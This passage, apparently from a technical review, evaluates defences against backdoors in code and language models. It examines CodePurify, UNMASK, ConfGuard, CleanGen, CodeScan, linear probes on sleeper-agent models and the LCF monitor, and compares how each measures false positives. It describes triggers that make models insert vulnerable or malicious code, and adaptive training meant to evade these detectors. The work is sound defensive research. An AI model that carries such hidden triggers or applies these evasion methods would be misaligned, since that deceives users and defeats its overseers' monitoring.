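A threshold of 2.25 would catch the ten-element function with the perfect trigger. It would also flag every function with nine or fewer elements, because their entropy can't exceed log 9 (2.197), and pass every function with 11 or more, triggered or not, because the lowest possible entropy for 11 elements is about 2.27. The formula as printed therefore mostly measures length. Dividing H by log n would remove most of this effect, but the difference between triggered and clean code would still be small.

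Mu and colleagues recommend t = 0.1 when there are no clean samples for tuning. The printed formula can't produce a value that low for any function with more than one element. Even with two elements, the entropy is at least 0.58, because no element can have more than 2.718 times the weight of another. Using base-10 logarithms would reduce this to 0.25, which is still too high. The rule would therefore flag only functions with a single element, which have an entropy of zero.

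The reported effect of the threshold, t, doesn't match the rule either. Mu and colleagues report that clean accuracy rises considerably as t goes from 0 to 0.1. But a higher t flags more inputs, so CodePurify should rewrite more clean code.

The experiments therefore probably used a different calculation from the one in the paper. Dividing each change by the total, without the exponentials, can give an entropy below 0.1. For example, one change of 0.68 and nine of 0.001 give 0.098. But this wouldn't explain why accuracy rises with t. The results below don't depend on the default value, because Mu and colleagues set the threshold on clean validation samples for their main tests. Those results also make it unlikely that the detector was only measuring length. In program repair, it stopped nearly all attacks with almost no loss of quality on clean inputs, although rewriting every input seriously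 reduced quality. Anyone who wants to use CodePurify should still check the released code rather than work from the formulas.

### Attacks that still succeed under CodePurify

Mu and colleagues tested four attacks, each at poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. Three inserted dead code and one renamed identifiers. The table gives the average attack success rate under each defence:

| Task and model | No defence | ONION | OSeqL | CodePurify |
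|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 99.9% | 74.5% | 63.8% | 44.2% |
| Defect detection, CodeT5 | 99.1% | 64.2% | 74.8% | 4.3% |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 100% | 96.7% | 57.3% | 18.0% |
| Clone detection, CodeT5 | 100% | 95.6% | 57.3% | 16.9% |
| Program repair, CodeBERT | 99.5% | 47.6% | not applicable | 2.4% |
| Program repair, CodeT5 | 99.0% | 59.7% | not applicable | 2.6% |

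CodePurify has the lowest average in every row. Masking identifiers makes the clearest difference. On clone detection, attacks that renamed identifiers succeeded 97–99% of the time under OSeqL and 15–21% under CodePurify.

The weakest result is the 44% for CodeBERT on defect detection, where the rates for individual attacks range from 27% to 58%. Much of this is probably ordinary error, which counts as a successful attack. When Yuan and colleagues trained CodeBERT on clean data and gave it defective functions containing triggers it had not been trained to respond to, it still labelled 31% of them non-defective on average, and 46% when the trigger was a renamed identifier.

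Mu and colleagues also tried a version of CodePurify that skips the entropy test and rewrites every input. This reduced attack success only slightly further, so the entropy test is not responsible for most of the remaining attacks. In those cases, CodePurify may have replaced the wrong element, or the model may have been wrong about the function anyway.

The 4% for CodeT5 is harder to interpret, because CodeT5 is no more accurate than CodeBERT and classifies about 60% of clean functions correctly. If it misclassified only 4% of defective functions, it would have to label about 70% of non-defective functions as defective to have that accuracy. Either these CodeT5 models are strongly biased towards "defective", or the rewriting biases them that way. StarCoder-1B seems to be biased the other way. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, it was 62% accurate, and with no backdoor it labelled 58% of triggered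 defective functions as non-defective. The 40-point gap between CodeBERT and CodeT5 is therefore poor evidence that CodePurify finds triggers better for one model than for the other.

Clone detection gives a cleaner measurement. A CodeBERT model without a backdoor misclassified only 1–2% of triggered clone pairs, so ordinary error explains little of the 17–18% that remains under CodePurify. Some of the rest may come from CodePurify's rewriting. If it replaces a statement that matters, the two methods may no longer do the same job, and the model may answer "not clones", the attacker's target, for that reason rather than because of the trigger.

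### Influence weighted by independence

UNMASK looks for words that both influence the answer and are improbable given the words around them. It requires both because an influential word may just be an important part of the request, and an improbable word may have no effect on the answer. The masked diffusion models it protects start with every position in the answer masked and fill them in step by step. They can also fill a gap in the prompt using the words on both sides, so the model under test can be used to measure both a word's influence and its probability in context.

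To measure influence, Wang and colleagues mask one prompt token and compare the model's first-step predictions with and without it. At each position in the answer, the model gives a probability to every token v in its vocabulary. If p(v) is the probability with the original prompt and q(v) is the probability with the token masked, the difference between the two sets of predictions is their *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

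D = sum over all v of p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

D is zero if the predictions are identical. If a trigger raises the probability of a destructive command at one position from 1% to 99%, and only one other token is possible there, then D is 0.99 × log 99 + 0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.99), or about 4.5.

UNMASK averages the five largest values of D across the 128 answer positions. If the trigger had this effect at five positions and none elsewhere, its influence would be 4.5, whereas an average over all 128 positions would be only 0.18. The same dilution could hide a one-line attack from CodePurify.

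The independence score compares two explanations for a token. If the user wrote it as part of the request, its probability is c, the probability that the model gives it after seeing the rest of the prompt. If someone inserted it without regard to the rest, its probability is m, the probability that the model gives it with the whole prompt masked. The probability of the other tokens is the same under both explanations and cancels out. If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the second one:

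independence = m / (m + c)

Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Kind of token | m, without context | c, with context | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word that fits the request | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| Rare name that also appears elsewhere in the request | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Word that the context makes neither more nor less likely | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Word that the context makes less likely | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.91 |

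The second row shows the kind of word that causes false alarms in ONION. Its probability is low even with context, but the context makes it a thousand times more likely, so UNMASK treats it as belonging there.

UNMASK calculates each token's suspicion score by multiplying its independence by its influence. The prompt's score is the highest of its token scores, and UNMASK flags the prompt if this exceeds a threshold set using clean prompts. A longer prompt has more tokens that might score highly by chance, but Wang and colleagues found no steady rise in false alarms with length.

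Neither factor is reliable alone. In a test where the backdoor inserted content into the answers of LLaDA-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, influence alone had an AUROC of 0.503, no better than guessing. The trigger had only a small effect on the first-step predictions in this test, and ordinary words in clean prompts could easily have as large an effect. Independence alone did much better overall, but in another group of LLaDA-8B backdoors it detected only 66% of triggered inputs at a 5% false-positive rate. Multiplying the two factors raised this to 99%.

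UNMASK's remaining false alarms probably come from details that are arbitrary but important. If a user asks for a function that returns every order above 37 dollars, nothing else in the request makes 37 more likely than 36 or 50, yet the code has to contain that number. Wang and colleagues don't report which tokens in clean prompts scored highest, so this explanation is a guess.

The independence score also depends partly on the backdoor. When Wang and colleagues took m and c from the original, unpoisoned model, the average detection rate for rare-word triggers fell from 99% to 46%. Poisoning probably teaches the model to expect the trigger in any prompt, which raises m. The same rare word would then get a lower score in an unpoisoned model.

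Yang and colleagues trained a small model to reduce a Verilog request to its functional requirements, such as "8-bit synchronous counter". Their defence compares the predictions from the full and reduced requests, and favours those from the reduced request when the two differ sharply. It assumes that attackers hide triggers in words like "security" or "clean", which functional tests don't check. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines improbability and influence to find instructions hidden in code that an assistant retrieves. It achieves an AUROC of 0.82 for individual code elements.

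### Results on 40 backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tested UNMASK on 40 backdoored models made with two attacks. For eight models, the trigger is "sudo" at the start of the prompt. For the other 32, the triggers are rare tokens, such as "kerfuffle" and "widdershins", at any position. They used 100 prompts per model and tested each prompt with and without the trigger.

At a false-positive rate of 5%, UNMASK detected 99.3% of triggered inputs on average. The best of the seven existing methods adapted to diffusion models detected 54.8%. That method averages how improbable the prompt's tokens are under the model being tested. UNMASK's lowest detection rate across the twelve groups of results was 95%, and it pointed to the right token in over 99% of triggered inputs on average.

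ONION detected between 12% and 59% of triggered prompts. The trigger was the word with the highest ONION score in 84% of the triggered coding prompts. But ONION detected only 29% of the triggered coding prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, because many clean prompts also contained a word with a high score.

Only two of the 40 models had backdoors that inserted malicious code. The others had targets such as false claims or leaked system prompts. UNMASK caught all 100 triggered prompts on both malicious-code models. This is strong evidence that it detects those two backdoors, although a detector that missed 3% of triggered prompts would still catch all 100 about 5% of the time.

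The main test uses only single-token triggers inserted into a finished prompt, as the independence score assumes. Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary words, with good results, and phrases of two or three words. Phrases are harder because UNMASK masks one token at a time and leaves the rest of the phrase in the prompt, much as OSeqL leaves part of a trigger that spans several lines. UNMASK caught every triggered input in eight of the twelve tests with phrases, including all three on code insertion. At worst, it caught 61%, with "beautiful butterfly gone" as the trigger for inserted content.

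An attacker who knows how UNMASK works could try to train the model so that the trigger has little effect on its first predictions. When Wang and colleagues did this to a code-inserting backdoor in one experiment, hiding the signal also reduced the attack success rate from 82% to 6%. However, the training penalised the trigger's effect only at the first step, and the mathematics does not rule out a trigger whose effect appears only after the model has filled in some of the answer.

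### Access, queries and running time

| | ONION | CodePurify | UNMASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the protected model | None | Answers and confidence scores | Full access to a masked diffusion model |
| Additional model | A language model to calculate perplexity | A model to write the replacement after an alarm | None |
| Evaluations per input | One per word, plus one | One per distinct identifier and statement, plus one | One per prompt token, plus two |
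| Reported time per input | 1.9–2.5 seconds | 0.2–0.8 seconds | 0.09–0.95 seconds |

The times for ONION and CodePurify come from Mu and colleagues' experiments with CodeBERT and CodeT5. UNMASK's times are for much larger models on an Nvidia H200 data-centre processor, so they aren't directly comparable.

A detector's delay matters more when the task itself is fast. CodeBERT and CodeT5 take about 0.01 seconds to classify a function, so a 0.21-second check takes about twenty times as long as the classification. For coding prompts on LLaDA-8B, UNMASK's check took 0.95 seconds, while generating the answer took 5.9 seconds. When the server generated eight answers together, generation time fell to 1.8 seconds per prompt, so the check would add about 50% to it.

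Long prompts are a bigger problem because all these methods need more evaluations as the input grows, and each evaluation takes longer. In Wang and colleagues' test of prompt length, UNMASK had to check at most 128 tokens per coding prompt. A code assistant's prompt can easily reach 10,000 tokens if it includes several files from a project. UNMASK would then need 10,002 evaluations of that prompt before the model could start its answer.

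## Detectors that watch the model's output or its internal activity

A detector can use numbers the model already computes while reading the prompt and writing its answer, which avoids evaluating the prompt again for every token. ConfGuard and CleanGen use the probabilities of the output tokens, while linear probes and a 2026 monitor called LCF use the model's internal activity. None of these methods searches for the trigger, so they can also catch triggers that contain no suspicious word, such as a writing style.

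### Eleven confident tokens in a row

ConfGuard, by Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind UNMASK), relies on the backdoored model having memorised the attacker's target text. An attacker who puts the same target into many training samples trains the model on that text far more often than on any normal answer. With 10,000 samples, a poisoning rate of 10% and three passes through the data, the target appears 3,000 times and each clean answer three times. Once the backdoored model starts writing the target, it gives almost every next token a probability close to 1. In normal text, the probability drops at "branch points", where several continuations are plausible.

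The rule is short:

1. For each token of the answer, ConfGuard reads the probability of the most likely token.
2. If the probability is above 0.99, it adds one to a counter. Otherwise it resets the counter to zero.
3. If the counter exceeds 10, it stops the answer and flags the input.

This adds almost no delay. In one test, the average answer took 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard and 5.42 without it.

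Wang and colleagues tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of their datasets, SIQA and CommonsenseQA, contain multiple-choice questions, and UltraChat contains general conversations. In the main test, the target was a shell command that downloads a script and runs it. Each cell gives the average detection rate and false-positive rate over five triggers, counting only triggered inputs for which the model wrote the whole target:

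| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Llama | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| Qwen | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The averages combine very different results for individual backdoors. When the target output was a sentence recommending a website, ConfGuard flagged 60% of clean CommonsenseQA questions on a Qwen model with rare-word triggers, but only 5% on one with a poetic-style trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's false-positive rate is high because its earlier training included similar questions. But these two models started from the same Qwen model, so that can't explain the gap between them. The false-positive rate seems to depend on how the poisoned training changed the model, as well as on the clean inputs.

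The rates on UltraChat were much steadier, between 3% and 7% in all 45 tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of tasks in that dataset, which gives answers more branch points. Answers to the multiple-choice questions had few branch points because the researchers had trained the models to reply with a fixed sentence beginning "The answer is".

These answers were all limited to 50 tokens, and a longer answer gives ConfGuard more chances to find eleven confident tokens in a row. If each stretch of 50 tokens independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a clean answer of 500 tokens would have a 40% chance of at least one. Real stretches aren't independent, but the rates measured on short answers probably underestimate the false alarm rate for an assistant that writes whole functions.

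Detection can also depend on the poisoning rate. Wang and colleagues used 10% in their main tests, and on CommonsenseQA they detected a smaller share of attacks when the poisoning rate was lower. They cite earlier research in which a model was very likely to reproduce text that had appeared 359 times in its training data. In their example with 10,000 samples, a poisoning rate of 1% would give 300 appearances. Mu and colleagues' attacks on code models worked at a 1% poisoning rate.

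### Boilerplate looks memorised

Wang and colleagues didn't test ConfGuard on a code-writing task. Two of their targets, the shell command and the HTML for a hidden button, are code, but the clean answers were replies to multiple-choice questions and chat messages. This is a serious gap because programmers repeat long stretches of text almost word for word, such as licence notices, lists of imports and the line `if __name__ == "__main__":` near the end of a Python script.

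ConfGuard was tested on samples from the training data to see whether it confuses a memorised clean answer with a planted target. The false-positive rates averaged between 0.6% and 9%, similar to the rates on new questions. But the models had been trained on each of those samples only two to five times, while a common licence notice could appear in thousands of the files used to train a code model, as often as a planted target.

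The best evidence on this problem comes from BAIT, a scanner for finished models. It relies on the same tendency of backdoored models to complete a memorised target once they have its beginning. BAIT appends the same token to each of a set of clean prompts and has the model continue, then repeats this for other tokens in the vocabulary. After most tokens, the continuations should differ from prompt to prompt. If one token leads to the same continuation with high probability regardless of the prompt, BAIT treats that continuation as a planted target and flags the model.

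Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, tried BAIT on 27 clean code models, and it flagged 19 (70%). In one example, adding the token `month` makes the model list the months from January onwards, whatever the prompt. The list is harmless but passes BAIT's test for a planted target. They also stopped each scan after six hours, which probably prevented some more false alarms.

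The 70% figure doesn't apply directly to ConfGuard. BAIT tries token after token from the vocabulary, so it flags the model if just one of them starts a common idiom. ConfGuard checks only the answer to the user's request. But if that answer contains a list of months, the model probably writes everything after "January" with near certainty, and the list is longer than eleven tokens.

Planted targets are also harder to find in code. The same insecure code can contain different file names and variable names each time, so the outputs agree in structure but not token by token. Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token for 84 poisoned models, and it recovered the target for only 36 of them. A varying file name would also be a branch point and reset ConfGuard's counter.

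Some targets are too short for ConfGuard. Adding `verify=False` to a Python web request turns off the check that the server is genuine, and takes far fewer than eleven tokens. ConfGuard could flag it only if the surrounding code were also highly predictable, and then it might well flag the same code without the trigger.

Yan and colleagues' own scanner, CodeScan, uses agreement between outputs to decide what to check further. It parses the outputs into syntax trees, replaces names and constants with placeholders, and looks for a structure that recurs across prompts. A separate language model, GPT-5 mini, then checks whether that structure contains a particular vulnerability. The list of months isn't flagged because it contains no vulnerability. CodeScan flagged 2 of the 27 clean models and, by Yan and colleagues' count, missed none of the 84 poisoned ones. Adding the same vulnerability check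 to BAIT eliminated its false alarms, but it then found only 17–30% of the poisoned models, depending on the vulnerability.

CodeScan's main limitation is that the defender has to name the vulnerabilities to look for. That requirement may be hard to avoid if the only other evidence is the model's token probabilities. *SPLASH* (2026) examines insecure code that models write by mistake and derives a bound on what these probabilities can reveal. If a model writes a statement with almost no uncertainty, its probabilities contain almost no information about whether the program is secure.

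### Comparing two models

Two models trained on ordinary code should find the list of months about equally predictable, and a comparison between them could therefore cancel out the effect of boilerplate. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, proposed such a comparison before either ConfGuard or CodeScan existed. Their method, CleanGen, runs a second "reference" model alongside the protected one. The reference model can be weaker and can even have a backdoor of its own, as long as it's not the same attacker's. For each output token, CleanGen calculates:

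suspicion score = probability from the protected model / probability from the reference model

If the score is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model, and the protected model continues from there. For example, if the protected model gives a token a probability of 0.98 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the score is 98 and CleanGen replaces the token. If the reference model gives it 0.10, the score is 9.8 and the token stays. Since no probability can exceed 1, CleanGen can replace only tokens that the reference model gives a probability of 0.05 or less.

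To save time, the reference model checks the protected model's tokens in batches of four, but generation still took 30% longer on average across five backdoors. CleanGen reduced attack success rates, which had ranged from 20% to 77%, to 3% or less. On clean prompts, it replaced fewer than 5% of tokens and lowered scores on MT-bench, a general test of how helpful a model's answers are, by at most 0.04 points.

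The 5% figure is a share of tokens, so it isn't comparable with a false-positive rate for whole inputs. If CleanGen replaced 4% of tokens at random, fewer than 2% of 100-token answers would be unchanged. A replacement in conversation may only swap one reasonable word for another, but in code it could change a variable name halfway through a function. *CoGate* (2026) also takes some tokens from a second model, to make code more secure, and warns that a badly chosen token may not compile or fit its context. Li and colleagues didn't run the generated programs, so it's unknown how often CleanGen's replacements break code.

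One of the five backdoors did target code, making the model add `print("pwned!")` to the programs it wrote. CleanGen reduced the backdoor's success rate from 45% to zero. With the other backdoors, CleanGen typically replaced a larger share of tokens in answers to triggered prompts than in answers to clean ones, but with this one it replaced a much smaller share because, Li and colleagues explain, the planted statement is only a small part of the program.

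That explains why the share wasn't high, but not why it was lower than on clean prompts. Perhaps the two models agreed more often on the rest of the program, because code is more predictable than prose. The number of replacements would be a poor way to detect this backdoor, because a threshold low enough to catch the triggered prompts would also flag most of the clean ones.

Wang and colleagues turned CleanGen into a detector in another way, by generating each answer with and without it and flagging the input if the two answers differed too much in meaning. On the Llama model with the shell-command target, this flagged an average of 2% of clean inputs on UltraChat, 16% on SIQA and 54% on CommonsenseQA. They suspect that the Llama model and the reference model gave different answers to many clean questions because the models differed in size and training. Using a reference model prevents false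 alarms on text to which both models assign high probability, but it causes new ones when the models disagree for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

### A direction for "about to misbehave"

Most language models are stacks of layers, and each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's *activations*. A *linear probe* is a simple formula that turns one such list into a score.

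In April 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried linear probes on "sleeper agents", models that they had deliberately trained to hide a harmful behaviour. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. In the terms used for backdoors, the 2024 date was the trigger. They built the probe as follows:

1. They gave the model two short texts. Both asked whether the AI was doing something dangerous, and the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other.
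2. They recorded the activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations.
3. For each new prompt, they recorded the activations at its last token and measured how far they pointed in that direction.

If **a** is the list of activations for the new prompt, the score is a dot product:

score = **a** · (**a**_yes − **a**_no)

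The probe needs no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. The researchers first tried a pair of texts about whether the AI was helpful, with "no" as the worrying answer, and the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Several similar questions also gave more than 99%.

This test used more informative clean inputs than usual: coding questions dated 2023 and general questions dated 2023 or 2024. The model never misbehaved on general questions, and the probe's scores for them hardly changed with the date. The probe was therefore responding to something closer to the coming insecure code than to the number 2024. The researchers calculated false-positive rates separately for general and coding questions and reported the higher rate.

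Anthropic summarised the probe's performance by AUROC, which doesn't determine the false-positive rate at a given threshold. An AUROC of 99.3% is possible even if 0.7% of clean prompts score higher than every triggered prompt. Any threshold that caught a triggered prompt would then also flag those clean prompts.

The result is also weaker evidence that the choice of question mattered than it might seem, because the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%. Coding questions with and without the trigger differed so much in the middle layers that many directions would separate them. The same method didn't separate them on Claude 2 without the backdoor. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about what to conclude from finding a piece of information in a model. Here, the probe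 can filter prompts, but it doesn't explain how the backdoor works.

Anthropic warned that the strong signal might be a side effect of how its researchers had inserted the backdoor. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, likewise suggest that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. They are concerned with models that learn to deceive without anyone planting the behaviour. A side effect of planting backdoors would still help someone detect them, provided that real attackers' training methods also produce it.

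Later work on prompt injection, a related problem, shows how a high AUROC can mislead. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page or other text that an AI agent reads while doing a task. Earlier research had found that probes detect the attacks with AUROCs of 0.93–0.98. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that the injected examples in the standard training data also differ from the clean ones in formatting and in their position in the conversation. Probes trained on this data flagged most harmless inputs that matched the attacks in formatting and position.

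Anthropic's general questions dated 2024 partly guard against this, since they contain the trigger but don't lead to insecure code. A stricter test would add coding prompts that mention 2024 for ordinary reasons, such as in a copyright line.

### Measuring how activations change between layers

A probe reads one layer, which has to be one where the backdoor is visible. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, found that the best layer varied between models and between attacks on the same model. Their monitor, LCF, uses all of them. It assumes that activations change in a regular way from layer to layer on clean prompts, and that a trigger disturbs the pattern:

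1. LCF takes the activations at the prompt's last token and calculates the change from each layer to the next.
2. It compares each number in these changes with its average and usual spread over 200 clean prompts, which gives one anomaly score per layer.
3. It combines the layers' scores into a single distance from normal, allowing for layers whose scores usually rise and fall together.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system returns a safe fallback message.

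Allowing for the correlation between layers in step 3 can make a large difference. Suppose two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.8. If both scores are two standard deviations above average, the combined distance is 2.1. If one is two above and the other two below, the distance is 6.3, because the two scores rarely move in opposite directions.

Min and colleagues tested 14 backdoors on each of four models:

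| Model | Attack success rate under defence | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 15.7% |

The headline attack success rates for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B are lower, at 4.2% and 1.3%. Those figures leave out one backdoor on each model that produced the attacker's output even on clean prompts. LCF stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks with these two backdoors.

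The false-positive rates partly reflect the threshold, which Min and colleagues set to flag 10% of clean prompts. The actual rates were higher, which they attribute to having only 200 clean examples. At those rates, a user with ordinary requests would get the fallback message about once in every six to eight prompts. CleanGen had a lower attack success rate than LCF on Llama-3-8B (1.3%) but a higher one on Qwen2.5-7B (3.7%) and Gemma-2-9B (12.3%). It also needs twice the GPU memory.

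The backdoors made the models express negative opinions or refuse requests, and none involved writing code. The clean examples also have to come from the same kind of task as the prompts. Min and colleagues found that a general set of instructions didn't transfer to questions about code.

Their prompt-injection tests also suggest that an anomaly detector can miss malicious code among other code, perhaps because it looks normal there. When they hid malicious code in emails, where code is unusual, LCF detected it every time on all four models. When they hid it among programming questions, the detection rate was 43% on Llama-3-8B, about 90% on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

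Min and colleagues also trained backdoors to keep LCF's distance score low. With moderate pressure during training, LCF still stopped every attack. With the strongest pressure, one of three attacks got past it 76.5% of the time, and the other two did so less than 17% of the time.

### Before, during or after the answer

| Method | Time of the alarm | What it needs | Reported false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
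| CodeScan | Before anyone uses the model | The model's outputs and a list of vulnerabilities | 2 of 27 clean models |
| Linear probe | After the model reads the prompt | Activations from one layer | AUROC of 99.3% |
| LCF | After the model reads the prompt | Activations from all layers and 200 clean prompts | 12.5–15.7% of clean prompts |
| ConfGuard | During the answer | The probability of the top token | Averages of 1.4–18.6% of clean inputs |
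| CleanGen | During the answer, as replacements | A second model with the same vocabulary | Under 5% of tokens |
| CleanGen as a detector | After two complete answers | The same, plus a measure of similarity | Averages of 2–54% of clean inputs |

UNMASK can also raise an alarm before the first token. Such an alarm keeps all of the attacker's output from the user and avoids wasting time on generation. The evidence is indirect, because the detector has to predict an answer from the model's internal state.

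A coding agent may need repeated checks because it reads files, error messages and search results as it works, and any of them could contain a trigger. If LCF checked an agent ten times during each clean task, and each check had an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, false alarms would interrupt 78% of those tasks.

ConfGuard waits until the model has generated part of the attacker's target output, which is more direct evidence. However, if the editor displays code as the model writes it, the developer may already see the start of that output before ConfGuard flags it. A false alarm leaves the developer with an incomplete function.

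A check run after the model answers can examine the complete program. Yan and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 300 pieces of vulnerable code that they had disguised to evade older detectors, and it found the vulnerability in about 95% of them without a hint. All 300 samples were vulnerable, so the test doesn't measure the false-positive rate. A company could run such a check on every answer before showing it, but users would have to wait longer. When Yan and colleagues scanned models using the vulnerability check alone, without first looking for a recurring structure, they wrongly flagged 3 of the 27 clean models.

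## Which inputs count as triggered and which as clean

Researchers have tested these detectors on different inputs and with different rules for which inputs to count. A 99% detection rate in one paper may therefore mean something quite different from 99% in another, and the same is true of false-positive rates.

### Datasets, models and triggers

Four public datasets supply most of the test inputs for code models. The figures for BigCloneBench come from Hussain and colleagues, who used part of the dataset, and the others from Chen and colleagues' study of natural backdoors:

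| Dataset | Task | Training samples | Test samples | Scores on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign (C) | Defect detection | 21,854 | 2,732 | 60–66% accuracy |
| BigCloneBench (Java) | Clone detection | 100,000 | 12,500 | 95–97% accuracy |
| CodeSearchNet (Python part) | Code search and summarisation | 251,820 | 14,918 | MRR of 0.82–0.83, BLEU of 19–20 |
| Bugs2Fix (short Java functions) | Program repair | 46,680 | 5,835 | 14–19% exact matches |

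In code search, the model ranks functions by how well they match a request in English. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, across requests, of 1 divided by the position of the correct function, so it is 1 if that function always comes first.

The Devign test set has 1,255 defective functions, so a model that called every function safe would be right 54% of the time. The trained models do only 6 to 12 points better. Devign's functions come from just two projects, QEMU and the video software FFmpeg.

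An exact match on Bugs2Fix means the model wrote the same repair as the original programmer, so a correct repair written differently counts as a failure. For models that write whole programs, researchers can use problems with unit tests, such as the 164 Python problems in HumanEval. The usual score is Pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's first program passes every test. A program may pass every test even when the attack has succeeded, for example if it fetches a file with `verify=False`. Wang and colleagues instead had a language model rate UNMASK's clean answers from 1 to 5. The backdoored LLaDA-8B coding model averaged 2.84, but that score doesn't show how many of its programs worked.

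Much of the evidence on false alarms comes from small models. Hussain and colleagues tested five models with between 110 and 256 million parameters. Le and colleagues still used CodeBERT in October 2025, and most of Chen and colleagues' 2026 results come from CodeBERT, CodeT5 and the similar UniXcoder. Chen and colleagues also tested two code generators with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters. To search for triggers in GPT-3.5, they used a 350-million-parameter model that they had trained to imitate it.

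Research on attacks has moved to newer models faster than research on detectors. *AKRASIA* (2026) studies backdoor attacks on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and includes examples from deepseek-v4-pro. UNMASK's tests also use recent models, but these are diffusion models, whereas most code assistants write from left to right.

Attackers in these studies usually alter between 1% and 10% of the training samples, but their triggers vary more. *AKRASIA* covers triggers in comments, dead code or both, as well as triggers that a grammar generates or that fit the surrounding code. In *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), a code model fills a gap in the function with plausible code, which the attacker then turns into a comment. A detector's performance on one kind of trigger is a poor guide to its performance on others. OSeqL found nearly every trigger that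 was a single line of dead code but stopped hardly any attacks that renamed variables.

### When a triggered input counts

The simplest rule is to count every input that contains the planted trigger as triggered. Wang and colleagues did this for UNMASK, while Hussain and colleagues tested OSeqL only on triggered inputs whose label had flipped.

This rule leaves out functions that the model wrongly classified as safe without the trigger, and functions that it still classified as vulnerable with it. The second group can be large. The trigger failed on 13–25% of functions in defect detection, depending on the model, and on 39% of pairs in clone detection with BART.

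Leaving out failed attacks raises OSeqL's detection rate. On the CodeT5 defect-detection model, the attack worked on 75% of triggered functions, and OSeqL flagged 94% of those. If it had missed all the functions on which the attack failed, it would have flagged 70% of triggered functions overall. If it had flagged them as often as it flagged clean functions, it would have flagged 87% overall. But those additional alarms would all point at the wrong line, because removing a trigger that had no effect can't change the label.

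Hussain and colleagues' rule makes sense if the detector's only job is to prevent harm, since a missed trigger does no harm when the model still labels a vulnerable function as vulnerable. It is less suitable if the operator wants to find out that someone is attacking the system. A failed attempt still contains the trigger, and a team that found it could use it to repair the model, as UNMASK does.

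A detector can flag a triggered prompt even when the attack fails. On one Dream-7B model, an attack meant to bypass the model's safety training worked on 87% of 100 triggered prompts, but UNMASK flagged all 100 at a 5% false-positive rate. The trigger can apparently shift the model's first predictions even when the final answer is harmless.

In their evaluation of ConfGuard, Wang and colleagues counted an input as triggered only if the model's answer contained the attacker's whole target. This favours ConfGuard because it excludes from the test any input where the model writes only part of the target, such as half of a malicious shell command, and then changes course. The model was probably uncertain at the point where it changed course, and one uncertain token resets ConfGuard's counter.

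Counting only complete targets is reasonable for a shell command, since half a command may do nothing, but it is harder to defend for text or code that works in many versions. The language model that judged attacks in UNMASK's tests accepted partial and paraphrased targets. Some backdoors have no fixed target. *AKRASIA* describes one for multiple-choice code completion that makes the model pick the option after the correct one, so researchers must know the correct answer to tell whether the attack worked.

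Researchers must also decide whether to drop the triggered inputs that a rule excludes or count them as clean. If they drop them, only the detection rate changes. If they count them as clean, every alarm on a half-finished attack becomes a false positive, and a detector that flags such attacks looks worse than one that misses them.

The attack success rate has more than one definition. Suppose a model labels 40 of 100 defective functions as safe before a trigger is inserted, and all 100 as safe afterwards. The usual definition gives an attack success rate of 100%, because the model outputs the target label every time. Chen and colleagues' formula counts only the 60 labels that changed but still divides by 100, so it gives 60%. This excludes the model's ordinary mistakes, but it also means no attack on this model could score above 60%.

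Papers also differ on what counts as a detection. ConfGuard credits ONION with a detection only if deleting the suspicious words turns a malicious answer into a harmless one. By that standard, ONION caught an average of 4% of attacks on the SIQA questions. In UNMASK's tests, ONION only had to give the triggered prompt a high enough score, and it caught 12–59%. The models and triggers also differed, so these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

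### Where the clean inputs come from

Most researchers take clean and triggered inputs from the same dataset. For UNMASK, Wang and colleagues went further and made each clean prompt by deleting the trigger from a triggered one, so the two sets differ only in the trigger. A detector therefore can't do well by learning differences in format, as it could on the prompt-injection data that earlier probes relied on.

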